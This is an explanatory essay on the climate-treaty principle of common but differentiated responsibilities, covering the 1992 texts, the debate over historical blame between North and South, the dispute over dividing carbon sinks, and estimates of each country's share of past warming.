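# Common but differentiated responsibilities: historical blame in climate politics and the costs of AI safety

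## What does "common but differentiated responsibilities" mean?

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law. It holds that all states must protect the climate but owe different amounts of effort, with developed countries expected to do the most. In 1992, governments wrote it into the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of environmental principles, and the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that now has 198 parties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, both adopted under that treaty, repeat the principle.

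Writers on the climate talks often divide the world into a Global North of richer, early-industrialised countries and a Global South of developing ones. These labels are imprecise, but the dispute over CBDR roughly follows them. Southern governments have used the principle for more than thirty years to argue that the North should cut its emissions first and pay more. Northern governments have mostly accepted the principle's wording but disputed what it commits them to. A similar question now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), because a few countries build the most capable systems while the risks, and the costs of guarding against them, may fall on many more.

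### Why old emissions still count

Carbon dioxide (CO2), the main gas behind global warming, stays in the air far longer than smog, which clears within days if traffic leaves a city. Oceans, soils and forests absorb roughly half of the CO2 people emit each year, but much of the rest remains for centuries, so this year's emissions add to what is left from the 1950s and the 1890s. Economists call a substance that builds up this way a stock pollutant. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the atmospheric concentration of CO2 will reach 427.7 parts per million this year, 54% above its pre-industrial level.

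Warming therefore depends mainly on cumulative emissions, meaning everything that people have emitted since a chosen start date, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. The UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, which the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes, gives a sense of the scale. Five years of CO2 emissions at the current rate come to about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. Dividing the second number by the first yields a rule of thumb:

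warming in °C ≈ 0.0005 × cumulative CO2 emissions in billions of tonnes

The rule leaves out methane and other gases, some of which break down within a decade or so, but it is good enough to show why past emissions matter. If a country emitted one billion tonnes a year throughout the twentieth century and then stopped, its 100 billion tonnes would account for about 0.05°C of warming. If a second country emitted nothing before 2000 and then four billion tonnes a year for ten years, it would top a table of annual emissions for 2010 in which the first country did not appear. Yet the second country would have caused only about 0.02°C of warming, and would need another fifteen years at the same rate to match the first.

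The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to calculate a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. Carbon Brief reports a remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, the stricter of the two temperature limits in the Paris Agreement. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's emissions from fossil fuels and land use at 43.3 billion tonnes, so at that pace the budget would last about three and a half years. The UN Environment Programme no longer expects the world to stay within it. The Mail & Guardian reports that returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century after overshooting would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air and storing it permanently. It is uncertain whether anyone can do this on such a scale.

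Countries have to share a fixed carbon budget, because whatever one country emits, others cannot emit if the limit is to hold. The countries that industrialised first drew on the budget before anyone was counting, and most of it is gone now that other countries want to grow by the same means.

### Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage

Climate change imposes several kinds of costs, which negotiators treat separately because the case for sharing each one is different. In a written statement to the International Court of Justice, the United States (2024) took its definitions from its national climate assessment. Mitigation means measures that slow future climate change by reducing emissions or removing CO2 from the atmosphere. Adaptation means adjusting to the current or expected climate. Loss and damage has no agreed definition in the treaties, but it generally refers to the harm that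 emission cuts and adaptation have not prevented.

In a low-lying island state, replacing a diesel generator with a solar plant is mitigation, building a sea wall is adaptation, and a village lost to the sea despite the wall is loss and damage. Every country gains a little from the solar plant, so other countries have a selfish reason to help pay for it, but the wall protects only the islanders. Any payment for the lost village comes after the harm, so it looks much more like compensation.

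Rich countries' promises in the 1992 UN climate convention grow weaker in much the same order. Under Article 4.3 they must provide "new and additional financial resources" to cover the "agreed full incremental costs" of climate measures in developing countries. An incremental cost is the extra that a country pays for the cleaner option, such as the difference in price between a wind farm and the coal plant it would otherwise have built. Article 4.4 commits rich countries to "assist" particularly vulnerable countries with the costs of adaptation, but sets no amount or share. The convention contains no promise on loss and damage. The closest provision is Article 4.8, under which the parties give "full consideration" to the actions necessary, including funding and insurance, to meet the needs of developing countries harmed by climate change. The phrase "loss and damage" entered the UN climate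 process only in 2007, in a decision the parties made in Bali.

### The wording of 1992

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is Principle 7 of the 27 in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 178 states adopted, according to a United Nations study. The principle has three sentences. Under the first, which is the "common" part, states shall cooperate to conserve, protect and restore the Earth's ecosystem. Under the second, which gives the principle its name, states have common but differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". In the third, the developed countries "acknowledge the responsibility that they bear" in the worldwide effort towards sustainable development, because of "the pressures their societies place on the global environment" and "the technologies and financial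 resources they command".

The drafters of this wording did not specify whether "contributions" were past or present, and they used the present tense for the pressures that societies "place" on the environment. The developed countries acknowledge a responsibility in the pursuit of sustainable development, which is weaker than a responsibility for damage. The drafters dealt with damage cautiously in Principle 13 of the Declaration. They asked states to develop further international law on liability and compensation, which suggests that they thought the existing law inadequate. In Principle 16, they included the idea that the polluter should bear the cost of pollution, as advice to national authorities about their own economies.

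The climate convention, which negotiators completed in May 1992, a few weeks before the Rio summit, words the principle differently. Under Article 3.1, the parties should protect the climate system "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Principle 7 does not include "and respective capabilities", and lawyers shorten the longer formula to CBDR-RC. The article continues, "Accordingly, the developed country Parties should take the lead in combating climate change". In treaty drafting, "should" is weaker than "shall". Article 3.1 also omits the clause about different contributions, so it does not explain why responsibilities differ.

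The convention mentions historical emissions in its preamble, where the parties set out their reasons but take on no duties. The preamble states that "the largest share of historical and current global emissions" came from developed countries. It adds that emissions per person in developing countries are "still relatively low" and that these countries' share of the world total "will grow to meet their social and development needs". This is a frank statement for a treaty that the United States and the European Community also accepted. It includes the facts on which the South's argument rests, but does not say that anyone owes anything as a result.

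Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on finance and technology. The same sentence describes economic and social development and the eradication of poverty as "the first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. "Will depend" can be read as a condition (no money, no action) or as a forecast of what poor states will manage without help. The link is clearly a condition in at least one place, Article 12.5, which requires a developing country to submit its first national report within three years of joining or of receiving the money to prepare it.

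### Past fault or present capacity

These texts support two different accounts of why the North should do more.

On the fault reading, developed countries owe more because they caused more of the problem. The best evidence for this is the phrase "in view of" in Principle 7, which makes differentiation a consequence of different contributions, along with the preamble's reference to historical emissions. "Fault" goes somewhat beyond the text, since a country can contribute to a harm without doing wrong, and neither document describes past emissions as wrongful. But people who read the principle this way usually do mean that the North should make up for what it has done. On the capacity reading, developed countries owe more because they are able to do more. The evidence for this is "respective capabilities" in Article 3.1 and the reference in Principle 7 to technologies and financial resources.

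The fault and capacity readings both assign large duties to a country that is rich and a large past emitter, as was typical in the North in 1992. But a state that grew rich recently, with few past emissions, owes little on the fault reading and a lot on the capacity reading. The reverse is true of a poor state with a century of coal-burning heavy industry. Capacity changes as economies grow or decline, so duties based on it should change too, whereas a country remains at fault for the CO2 it has added to the atmosphere even if it later becomes poor. A payment is compensation for damage on the fault reading, but on the capacity reading it is assistance, and the country giving it may reasonably expect a say in how the recipient spends it.

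The United States tried to limit what Principle 7 could commit it to as early as the Rio conference. IISD, a research institute whose bulletin covers UN environmental negotiations, reports that every other country there agreed not to reopen the text of the Declaration, and that none would have supported the Americans in doing so. The US delegation therefore filed a written statement of its own interpretations. On Principle 7, as the United States quoted the statement to the Court in 2024, it accepted "the special leadership role of the developed countries" and attributed that role to their industrial development, experience, wealth and technical expertise. It rejected any interpretation that would imply that it accepted "any international obligations or liabilities, or any diminution in the responsibilities of developing countries".

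The United States thus accepts the capacity reading and expressly rejects the other one. Such a statement records how one government understands a text and does not change the text for anybody else. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the United States ever agreed to pay for past emissions through Principle 7.

In 2024 the United States went further, telling the Court that neither the UNFCCC nor the Paris Agreement explains why responsibilities differ, refers to "historical responsibility" or bases any obligation on historical emissions, and that the omission was intentional. This accurately describes the operative articles and is probably the best argument for the capacity reading. But it is selective, and it comes from a large past emitter in a case about legal consequences. The preamble does mention historical emissions, though not historical responsibility. Principle 7 does give a reason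 for the difference, and it names different contributions before resources. The American statement quotes that sentence in a footnote but does not discuss it. The 1992 texts seem to recognise unequal contributions as a ground for unequal effort, without attaching liability to them.

### Annex I, the G77 and the consensus rule

The principle was too open to apply without naming countries. Article 1 of the convention defines nine terms, but not "developed country" or "developing country", so the drafters attached lists of countries instead. Annex I lists the European Economic Community and 35 countries. These are the Western industrial states, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey and eleven former communist economies, including Russia and Ukraine. All parties to the convention must compile inventories of their emissions and run climate programmes. Annex I parties must also adopt policies to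 limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. Only the parties in Annex II, a shorter list that leaves out the former communist countries, must also provide finance.

The lists do not settle which reading is right. Ability to pay would explain why Russia, Poland and their neighbours are not on the list of payers. Their heavy industrial emissions better explain why they are among the countries with stronger duties to cut. Neither annex sets an income or emissions threshold, so a country does not change category by growing richer. Under Article 4.2(f), changes to the lists require "the approval of the Party concerned". The United States argued that by 2015 some countries outside Annex I had a larger share of historical emissions or a higher income per person than many inside it.

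Most of the countries outside Annex I negotiate together as the G77 and China. The Group of 77 began in 1964 as an alliance of 77 developing countries at the United Nations and now has more than 130 members; China works alongside it. The bloc gives small delegations more influence than they would have alone, but its members want different things from a climate treaty. For example, Article 4.8's list of countries with special needs includes both small islands threatened by rising seas and economies that depend on selling fossil fuels, which would lose income if the treaty succeeded in reducing fossil fuel use.

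The treaty's members make decisions at a yearly meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP). Each party has one vote under Article 18, and Article 7.3 allows the COP to adopt rules that require "specified majorities" for particular decisions. But Article 7.2(k) requires the COP to adopt those rules by consensus, and the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. In practice, the COP therefore decides by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no party formally objects. The convention does allow a three-quarters majority to adopt an amendment as a last resort, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it.

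The Southern majority therefore cannot vote liability for past emissions into the treaty, nor can the Northern minority remove CBDR from it. Other UN summits work in a similar way. Chee reported in *“Common but differentiated responsibilities” under threat* that, before the 2012 conference marking twenty years since Rio, the United States called for deleting the principle from the draft outcome document, but the final document reaffirmed the principle.

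## Why did developing countries reject the idea that all countries share the blame?

Any party to the UNFCCC can block a decision, so the parties can divide the work only on terms that nearly all of them accept. They disagree about those terms partly because they disagree about what kind of problem climate change is. Many economists treat it as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it and all end up worse off. On this view, every country contributes to the problem for the same reason. Governments in the Global South, however, have mostly described climate change as damage that the industrial countries did to something that belonged to everyone.

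### Hardin's pasture

Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* traces the economists' argument to 1832, when the Oxford political economist William Forster Lloyd asked why cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted". Lloyd reasoned that a herdsman who adds a cow to a full pasture keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss of grass.

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a "pasture open to all" on which war, poaching and disease have kept the numbers of people and animals down for centuries. Once life becomes stable, each herdsman sees that he gains by adding another animal, and they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or stupid. Hardin's main worry was population growth, but he applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put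 waste into a commons instead of taking grass out. The essay opens with the nuclear arms race as an example of a problem with "no technical solution". Hardin's remedy for overuse was rules and penalties that the users themselves accept, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

The best-known objection to Hardin comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described villages, fishing communities and irrigation districts that had managed shared resources for generations without ruining them. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about unmanaged commons. But Ostrom's communities were mostly small, and their members could watch one another and punish cheats. The atmosphere is closer to Hardin's pasture than most real pastures are, because nearly 200 governments draw on it, nobody can fence it, and no authority stands above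 those governments.

### A game with four countries

Suppose the world consists of four equal countries, each deciding whether to cut its emissions. A country that cuts gives up 5, but the slower warming is worth 2 to each of the four countries, including the one that cuts.

| Countries that cut | Result for each country that cuts | Result for each country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | – |
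| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all four countries cut emissions, each receives 4 × 2 = 8, pays 5 and is left with 3. If one of them then stops cutting, it receives 3 × 2 = 6 and keeps all of it. A country's own cut brings it 2 and costs it 5, so it loses 3 by cutting, whatever the others do. Each country therefore does best by not cutting, but if none of them cut, all four end up with 0 instead of 3. Economists call it free-riding when a country benefits from the others' cuts without making its own.

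A treaty helps only if countries want to stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), asked which agreements would last with nobody to enforce them. By his reasoning, the treaty in this game would have three members. Three countries that cut together get 1 each. If one left, the other two would be on −1 each and would give up, so the one that left would fall to 0 and is better off staying. A treaty among all four is not stable, because any member can leave, expect the other three to keep cutting, and get 6 instead of 3. Barrett found that agreements tend to attract many members when cooperation achieves little more than countries would have achieved on their own, and few members when it could achieve a lot.

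William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, proposed a solution to free-riding in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries that cut their emissions would form a club and put a tariff on imports from countries that did not. In the four-country game, the free-rider's advantage is 6 − 3 = 3, so a tariff that cost it more than 3 in lost trade would make joining the better choice. Nordhaus concluded from simulations that fairly small tariffs could hold a large club together. Political scientists have since disputed whether free-riding is what holds governments back, but the logic of the free-riding argument is hard to fault. It explains why countries that all want a stable climate may fail to protect it, without assuming that anyone is wicked.

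From a Southern point of view, its weakness is that it ignores the four countries' past emissions. Suppose those emissions have already done damage worth 12. Country A caused 9 of this and the other three caused 1 each, but all the damage falls on those three, 4 apiece. The next table shows each country's position if all four now cut their emissions.

| Who bears the 12 | Country A | Each of the other three |
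|---|---|---|
| The damage stays where it fell | 3 | −1 |
| All four split it equally | 0 | 0 |
| Each pays for what it caused | −6 | 2 |

In every row, a country that stopped cutting would still be better off by 3. No present choice can change the damage, so it doesn't affect the choice between cutting and not cutting. Economists call this a sunk cost, and they are right to leave it out of that decision. But the three rows are very different outcomes for A and its neighbours, and studying the game can't tell anyone which to choose. Someone who concludes that nobody owes anything for the damage because it is sunk has picked the top row without giving a reason.

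### From Founex to Beijing

Developing countries were asking who should bear environmental costs well before climate change reached the diplomatic agenda. In June 1971, a year before the first large UN conference on the environment was due to open in Stockholm, its organisers brought 27 experts to Founex, a village near Geneva. Gamani Corea of the Central Bank of Ceylon chaired the panel, and most of its members were economists or planners. The United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971) reprints their report and adds that many people in developing countries doubted whether the new concern for the environment was relevant to their more urgent needs.

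The Founex panel answered that poor countries had different environmental problems. Concern about the environment had grown out of the problems of industrialised countries, which came largely from a high level of development, with its heavy industry, traffic and sprawling cities. The worst environmental problems in poor countries were unsafe water, bad housing, poor sanitation, disease and natural disasters. These reflected a lack of development, so the panel wrote that development there "becomes essentially a cure".

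The panel then asked how industrialised and developing nations would share the higher cost of growth that came with protecting the environment. Its members reported "misgivings" in developing countries that their weak bargaining power would force them to carry part of the extra burden. These countries feared that rich countries might use environmental standards to keep out imports, recycle materials they had previously bought from poor countries, or spend aid money on their own clean-up. The UN paper that accompanied the report added that poor countries might have to buy expensive low-pollution technology whether or not they needed it.

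The panel was thinking about the cost of future protection, and hardly at all about compensation for the past. Its main claim also doesn't carry over easily to climate change. Development does cure dirty water, because a richer town can afford pipes and a treatment plant, but it has not generally cured CO2 emissions, which have risen in most countries as they industrialised. An idea in the accompanying paper fits the later dispute better. The paper described the environment's capacity to absorb waste as something that "must now be regarded as an economic resource", and observed that poorer countries had mostly used less of theirs. In 1971 the UN meant a country's own air, land and rivers. It concluded that some poor countries might have an advantage in attracting industry, though it warned them against importing pollution too. Twenty years later, two Indian environmentalists applied a similar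 idea to the whole atmosphere.

Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, made the Founex argument at the Stockholm conference in June 1972. She was the only head of government to speak there besides the host, Olof Palme of Sweden. In her best-known line, she asked, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" She was arguing that a government cannot ask villagers to spare the forest while they depend on it for food and fuel, so it has to deal with poverty first, though people who quote the line often take it as blaming the poor. She also told the delegates that many of the rich countries had gained their head start by dominating other peoples and exploiting their own, which is closer to an accusation than anything in the Founex report. The declaration that the conference adopted attributed most environmental problems in developing countries to underdevelopment.

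By 1991 the accusation had become developing countries' main argument. That June, a few months after negotiations on the climate convention began, ministers from 41 developing countries met in China and issued the Beijing Ministerial Declaration on Environment and Development. They held developed countries mainly responsible for damage to the global environment since the Industrial Revolution. They wanted responsibility for greenhouse gases judged on historical and cumulative emissions as well as current ones, and concluded that the countries that had polluted most must contribute more. They added that developing countries could not be expected to accept any obligations in the near future.

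Over twenty years, developing countries had shifted their argument from their own needs to rich countries' fault. Climate science probably contributed to this shift. It is hard to blame a factory in Birmingham for bad sanitation in Lagos, but CO2 from Birmingham warms Lagos, and people can measure those emissions. In 1992 the ministers got only part of what they wanted, a mention of historical emissions in the convention's preamble.

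### How to share out the ocean

A quarrel over the report *World Resources 1990-91* showed how much the blame for global warming can depend on how emissions are counted. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research centre in Washington, produced the report with two UN agencies. It contained data on 146 countries and a ranking of countries by greenhouse gas emissions. The United States came first, followed by the Soviet Union, Brazil, China and India. According to Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, WRI concluded that developing countries as a group contributed nearly half of the problem, which astonished people who thought Northern coal and oil caused global warming.

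Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and campaigning group in New Delhi, replied in a 1991 pamphlet, *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A case of environmental colonialism*. They objected above all to how WRI had dealt with sinks (the oceans, forests and soils that take CO2 out of the air). Agarwal told Garton in *Greenhouse*, an article for an Australian newspaper, "The exercise of blaming developing countries has already begun".

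To rank countries by what they added to the atmosphere, WRI had to subtract the emissions that sinks absorbed, which meant deciding how much of that absorption to credit to each country. It credited absorption in proportion to emissions, so a country with a tenth of the world's emissions received a tenth of the world's absorption. The objection, as Down To Earth, a magazine that Agarwal founded, summarised it, was that this gave the biggest polluter the biggest share. Agarwal and Narain regarded the sinks as the common heritage of humanity and divided them equally among all people. Each country then had a quota in proportion to its population, and only emissions above the quota counted against it.

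The two methods can be written in a line each. If a country emits *e* out of a world total *E*, has a population *p* out of a world total *P*, and the sinks absorb *S* altogether, then:

WRI: net emissions = *e* − *S* × (*e* / *E*)

Agarwal and Narain: net emissions = *e* − *S* × (*p* / *P*), or zero if this is negative

Around 1990, human activities released about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, of which sinks absorbed 3.6 billion and 3.4 billion stayed in the air, according to *Carbon sinks and responsibility indices*, part of a United Nations University book on who should pay for climate policy. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of CO2.) At the time, the United States, with about 5% of the world's people, emitted roughly 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year from fossil fuels, while India, with about 16%, emitted roughly 0.15 billion.

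| Billion tonnes of carbon a year | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from fossil fuels | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Net emissions by WRI's method | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Equal share of the sinks | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Net emissions by Agarwal and Narain's method | 1.12 | 0 |

With WRI's method, American net emissions are almost nine times India's. With the other method, India has no net emissions and leaves about 0.43 billion tonnes of its quota unused. These rough figures cover only fossil fuels, whereas both studies also counted deforestation and methane. Agarwal and Narain's own result was less favourable to India, which they concluded "can double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the world's climate". In their ranking, India and China practically disappeared from the list of countries causing global warming, and the industrial countries' shares rose. Brazil did not benefit in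 the same way, because forest clearing gave it high emissions per person.

WRI's method has a reasonable physical basis. The sea takes up CO2 from Delhi as readily as CO2 from Detroit, so every tonne has the same chance of staying in the air, and it makes sense to divide the sinks in proportion to emissions. The critics also seem to have overlooked that each country's share of the net total equals its share of the gross total, because the method reduces every country's emissions by the same fraction. For any one gas, WRI would have reached the same ranking without the sinks, so subtracting them did not favour the United States over India. Nor did WRI play down American emissions. Its associate director had said of the country's CO2 emissions, in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Surge in U.S. Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (1989), "We're No. 1 in the world by a substantial amount".

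Agarwal and Narain's method, on the other hand, measures how far each country's emissions exceed an equal share, not their physical effect on the climate. Adding together every country's emissions above its quota gives a total larger than the amount of carbon that stays in the air, because the sum leaves out the unused quotas of countries like India, which Agarwal and Narain wanted those countries to be able to sell. Carbon from an Indian power station warms the planet whether or not India is within its quota. The excess over an equal share is worth measuring, but whether it amounts to a country's contribution to global warming depends on whether equal shares are the right entitlement, and no measurement can settle that.

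### What the critics said

In 1992 the journal *Global Environmental Change* asked six researchers to comment on the pamphlet, and their views did not split neatly between North and South. Zhao Songqiao, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought "environmental colonialism" was too strong a term. Another contributor, whose comment appears in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, complained that Agarwal and Narain had accused WRI of "mathematical jugglery" and then done some themselves. He called dividing sinks by population the "basic flaw" in their argument, because the number of people in a country has nothing to do with how much carbon the oceans absorb. He also pointed out that countries with growing populations would get growing quotas. Hardin, who thought population growth was the tragedy, would have objected to this even more strongly.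 Using population figures from a fixed year or counting only adults could address the problem. The contributor still saw "justice in the political argument" about who should carry the burden of cutting emissions.

*Carbon sinks and responsibility indices* raises a more damaging objection, which is that the sinks are not a fixed endowment that people can divide up. Some absorb more as the concentration of CO2 rises and others absorb less, so the 3.6 billion tonnes were largely a response to earlier emissions. Before people disturbed the carbon cycle, natural sinks and sources were almost in balance. If the world had limited its emissions to exactly what the sinks absorbed in 1990, the sinks would therefore have shrunk, so Agarwal and Narain's quotas could not have been permanent.

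Forests make it harder to agree on each country's share. Nobody knew in the early 1990s where 1.6 billion of the 7 billion tonnes of carbon went, but many scientists suspected that northern hemisphere forests had absorbed it. If each country could claim credit for its own trees, rich countries might deduct that carbon from their totals while tropical countries were charged for deforestation. But the northern forests were generally still far smaller than they had been before people cleared them. According to one estimate in the chapter, half of all the deforestation humans had ever caused took place before 1850. It is not obvious why Brazil should pay for clearing its forest in the 1980s if England pays nothing for clearing most of its own many centuries earlier.

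The chapter solved this by counting only fossil fuels, leaving out forests and farming. Almost no coal or oil burns naturally, so the baseline is close to zero, and most of the burning is recent enough to assign to countries that still exist. This discards Agarwal and Narain's method but comes close to their conclusion, as Susan Subak's calculations show. In *Assessing emissions*, another chapter of the same book, she calculated the industrialised countries' share of world emissions in five ways.

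| What is counted | Industrialised countries' share |
|---|---|
| CO2 from energy since 1860 | 86% |
| CO2 from energy and land clearing since 1860 | 68–80% |
| Current CO2 from energy | 72% |
| Current CO2 from energy and deforestation, and some methane | 57% |
| Current emissions of the main gases from all sources | 52–57% |

WRI's "nearly half" for developing countries is close to the bottom row. It was a defensible estimate of their share of greenhouse gas emissions at the time. It came from counting current emissions and including farming and forests, and had little to do with the sinks. Agarwal and Narain could have challenged it by starting the count in 1860, without dividing the ocean sink by population. That count could also have used better data, since Subak considered estimates of CO2 from energy since 1860 more accurate than estimates of current emissions from farming and changes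 in land use.

She also noticed that people's views on method tend to match their interests. New Zealand had twenty methane-emitting sheep per person, so a New Zealander might prefer a treaty that covered only CO2. A Swiss citizen, whose emissions came mostly from fossil fuels, might want it to cover the other gases too. Someone from newly industrialised Singapore would be glad if it counted historical emissions.

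### Subsistence and luxury emissions

Agarwal and Narain also objected to how WRI counted methane. WRI converted it into an equivalent amount of CO2 and added the two together, so emissions from a subsistence farmer's rice field in West Bengal and a large car in North America went into the same total. Agarwal and Narain thought it wrong to treat emissions that people need for survival like emissions that come from luxury.

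The American philosopher Henry Shue developed the point in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Subsistence emissions are those that people must produce to meet their basic needs, such as the methane from a family's only rice field or the smoke from its cooking fire. Luxury emissions come from things that people want but could do without. The Founex panel had made a similar distinction in 1971, when it observed that spending on basic necessities generally does less harm to the environment than "discretionary consumption". Shue went beyond this comparison of harm and argued that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep their luxuries.

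Shue was arguing against a proposal, popular with some American lawyers and economists at the time, for a comprehensive treaty that would count every gas and every source together and make the cheapest cuts first. He objected that "even in an emergency one pawns the jewelry before selling the blankets". Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $10 in lost income if a poor farmer stops growing rice, and $50 if people in a rich suburb drive less. The cheapest-first rule would start with the rice. But the rice is cheap to give up only because the farmer earns so little from it, and he may have nothing else to eat.

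Defenders of the comprehensive approach can answer that emissions can be cut where it is cheapest while someone else pays. The suburb could pay the farmer enough to leave him better off. This meets the objection if someone actually pays him and he is free to refuse, but a treaty that only set a target for his country would guarantee neither. Subak also raised a practical difficulty with cutting farm emissions. An operator can capture methane from a coal mine or landfill without closing it. Cutting emissions from rice or livestock would probably mean producing less food, though better feed and breeding might help with some animals.

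Both North and South produce emissions from luxuries, such as a businessman's second car in Delhi, and from necessities, such as heating for a pensioner in Glasgow. If need exempts emissions, it exempts them in every country, and a government cannot claim the exemption for its wealthy citizens because others are poor. A steel mill in a developing country is harder to classify. Nobody needs one to survive this year, but a poor country may need one to stop being poor. Southern governments would probably have called the mill a necessity, as Gandhi's argument implies, but a fixed carbon budget has much less room for steel mills than for growing rice.

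### Two questions about one atmosphere

The two diagnoses are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. The commons game explains why governments with very different pasts all prefer that others cut emissions. India's low past emissions give it no selfish reason to cut now. Making the United States pay for the coal Americans burned in the 1950s would not give it a reason to burn less next year either, unless it expected to be billed for that too. The historical argument is about who should bear the costs, which the game does not determine, as the 12 units of damage showed. In their statements from Founex to Beijing, developing countries did not deny that countries free-ride.

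Developing countries rejected a conclusion that people draw from the commons story, that the herdsmen are equally to blame because they all behave alike. That conclusion holds only if the herdsmen started together with similar herds. If one has grazed a hundred cattle for a century and another has just bought his first cow, a rule that each must give up one animal ruins only the newcomer. The game leaves out this difference because it starts every country at zero. If each person has an equal claim on the atmosphere, as Agarwal and Narain argue, the big emitters were already far over their share before the first move.

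The two ways of thinking do conflict over what a treaty can contain. Country A gains 3 if all four countries cut emissions, so it would lose by signing any treaty that required it to pay more than 3 for the past. But it caused damage worth 9, and the other three may think it owes at least that much. A would prefer no treaty to one that made it pay 9. Free-riding then has little to do with the deadlock, since all four countries might be willing to cut if they could agree on who pays how much. In reality, the gap between what industrial countries would accept and what others think they owe depends on the gains from cooperation and on how close the industrial countries' share of the damage is to A's three quarters.

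## How much of the warming have rich countries caused?

Estimates of the industrialised countries' share of the warming since 1850 range from about 45% to about 62%, below the invented figure of three quarters used for Country A. The estimates differ mainly because researchers choose to count different things, and much less because of doubts about the data.

Jones, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions*, estimated how much each country's emissions warmed the planet between 1851 and 2021. For CO2, they multiplied a country's cumulative emissions by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The world emitted 2,471 billion tonnes over the period, which gives 1.11°C of warming, and the United States caused 0.23°C of that. The multiplier is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.63°C. The national shares are much more certain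 than the temperatures, because the same multiplier applies to every country and cancels out when one country's warming is divided by the world's.

Other researchers compare two runs of a climate model, one with a country's emissions and one without. *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions* uses this method. The differences do not necessarily add up to the total warming, partly because each extra tonne of CO2 traps slightly less heat than the one before. If they don't add up, the researchers have to scale the results to fit.

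### Coal, forests and methane

The table below gives national shares, counted in several ways. The figures that stop in 2021 come from Jones and colleagues. The count to 2025 comes from Evans's *World's biggest historic polluter* (2026), and the rows on colonies and trade come from Carbon Brief's *How colonial rule radically shifts historical responsibility for climate change* (2023). The shares for this year alone come from the *Global carbon budget*, published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

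| What is counted | United States | EU27 | UK | China | India | Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2, 1851–2021 | 24.4% | 16.9% | 4.3% | 14.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% |
| Fossil and land-use CO2, 1851–2021 | 20.9% | 11.8% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 51.9% |
| CO2, methane and nitrous oxide, 1851–2021 | 17.3% | 10.4% | under 3% | 12.3% | 4.8% | 44.8% |
| Fossil and land-use CO2, 1850–2025 | 20% | 12% | – | 13% | – | – |
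| The same to 2023, with colonial emissions charged to the ruler | 21% | 13.6% | 5.1% | 12.1% | 2.9% | – |
| The same, also adjusted for trade since 1990 | – | – | 5.3% | 11.1% | 2.8% | – |
| Fossil CO2 in 2026 alone | 13% | – | – | 32% | – | – |

The EU's 13.6% is Carbon Brief's figure for the EU and the UK together, minus the UK's share. Carbon Brief took most of its emissions data from Jones and colleagues, so their close agreement is not an independent check.

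Annex I is a poor match for "rich countries" because it includes former communist countries. Annex II leaves these out, and its members caused 49% of the warming from fossil CO2, 40% of that from all CO2 and 34% of that from the three gases together. On a purely physical count, rich countries have caused between a third and a half of the warming.

Land use makes a large difference because countries cleared their forests at different times. It accounts for about 30% of the world's CO2 warming since 1850, but for 85% of Brazil's and 83% of Indonesia's. Germany and France had cleared much of their land before 1850. Since then, their forests have absorbed more CO2 than land clearing released, which slightly offsets their fossil emissions.

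The data on land-use emissions are also much weaker than the data on fossil emissions. Jones and colleagues put the uncertainty in annual fossil CO2 emissions at 5% for Annex I countries and 10% for others. For land-use emissions, the uncertainty is 50% globally and probably higher for a single country. In China's case, one of the underlying datasets shows forests expanding since the middle of the twentieth century, while another shows widespread forest loss.

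Methane needs a different formula because it lasts only about nine years in the air. If a country emits the same amount every year, the amount of its methane in the air soon levels off, so further warming depends mostly on whether its emissions rise or fall. Suppose two countries each emit 10 million tonnes of methane a year from farming. One has done so since before 1850 and the other began in 2002, so by 2021 the old emitter had released more than eight times as much since 1850. But under the formula that Jones and colleagues used, the old emitter's methane counted as about 13 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2021 and the newcomer's as about 25 billion.

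This is reasonable physics for measuring what has changed since 1850, but as a way of sharing blame it favours countries that were already large emitters when the count began. Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner made this objection in *Unintentional Unfairness When Applying New Greenhouse Gas Emissions Metrics at Country Level* (2019).

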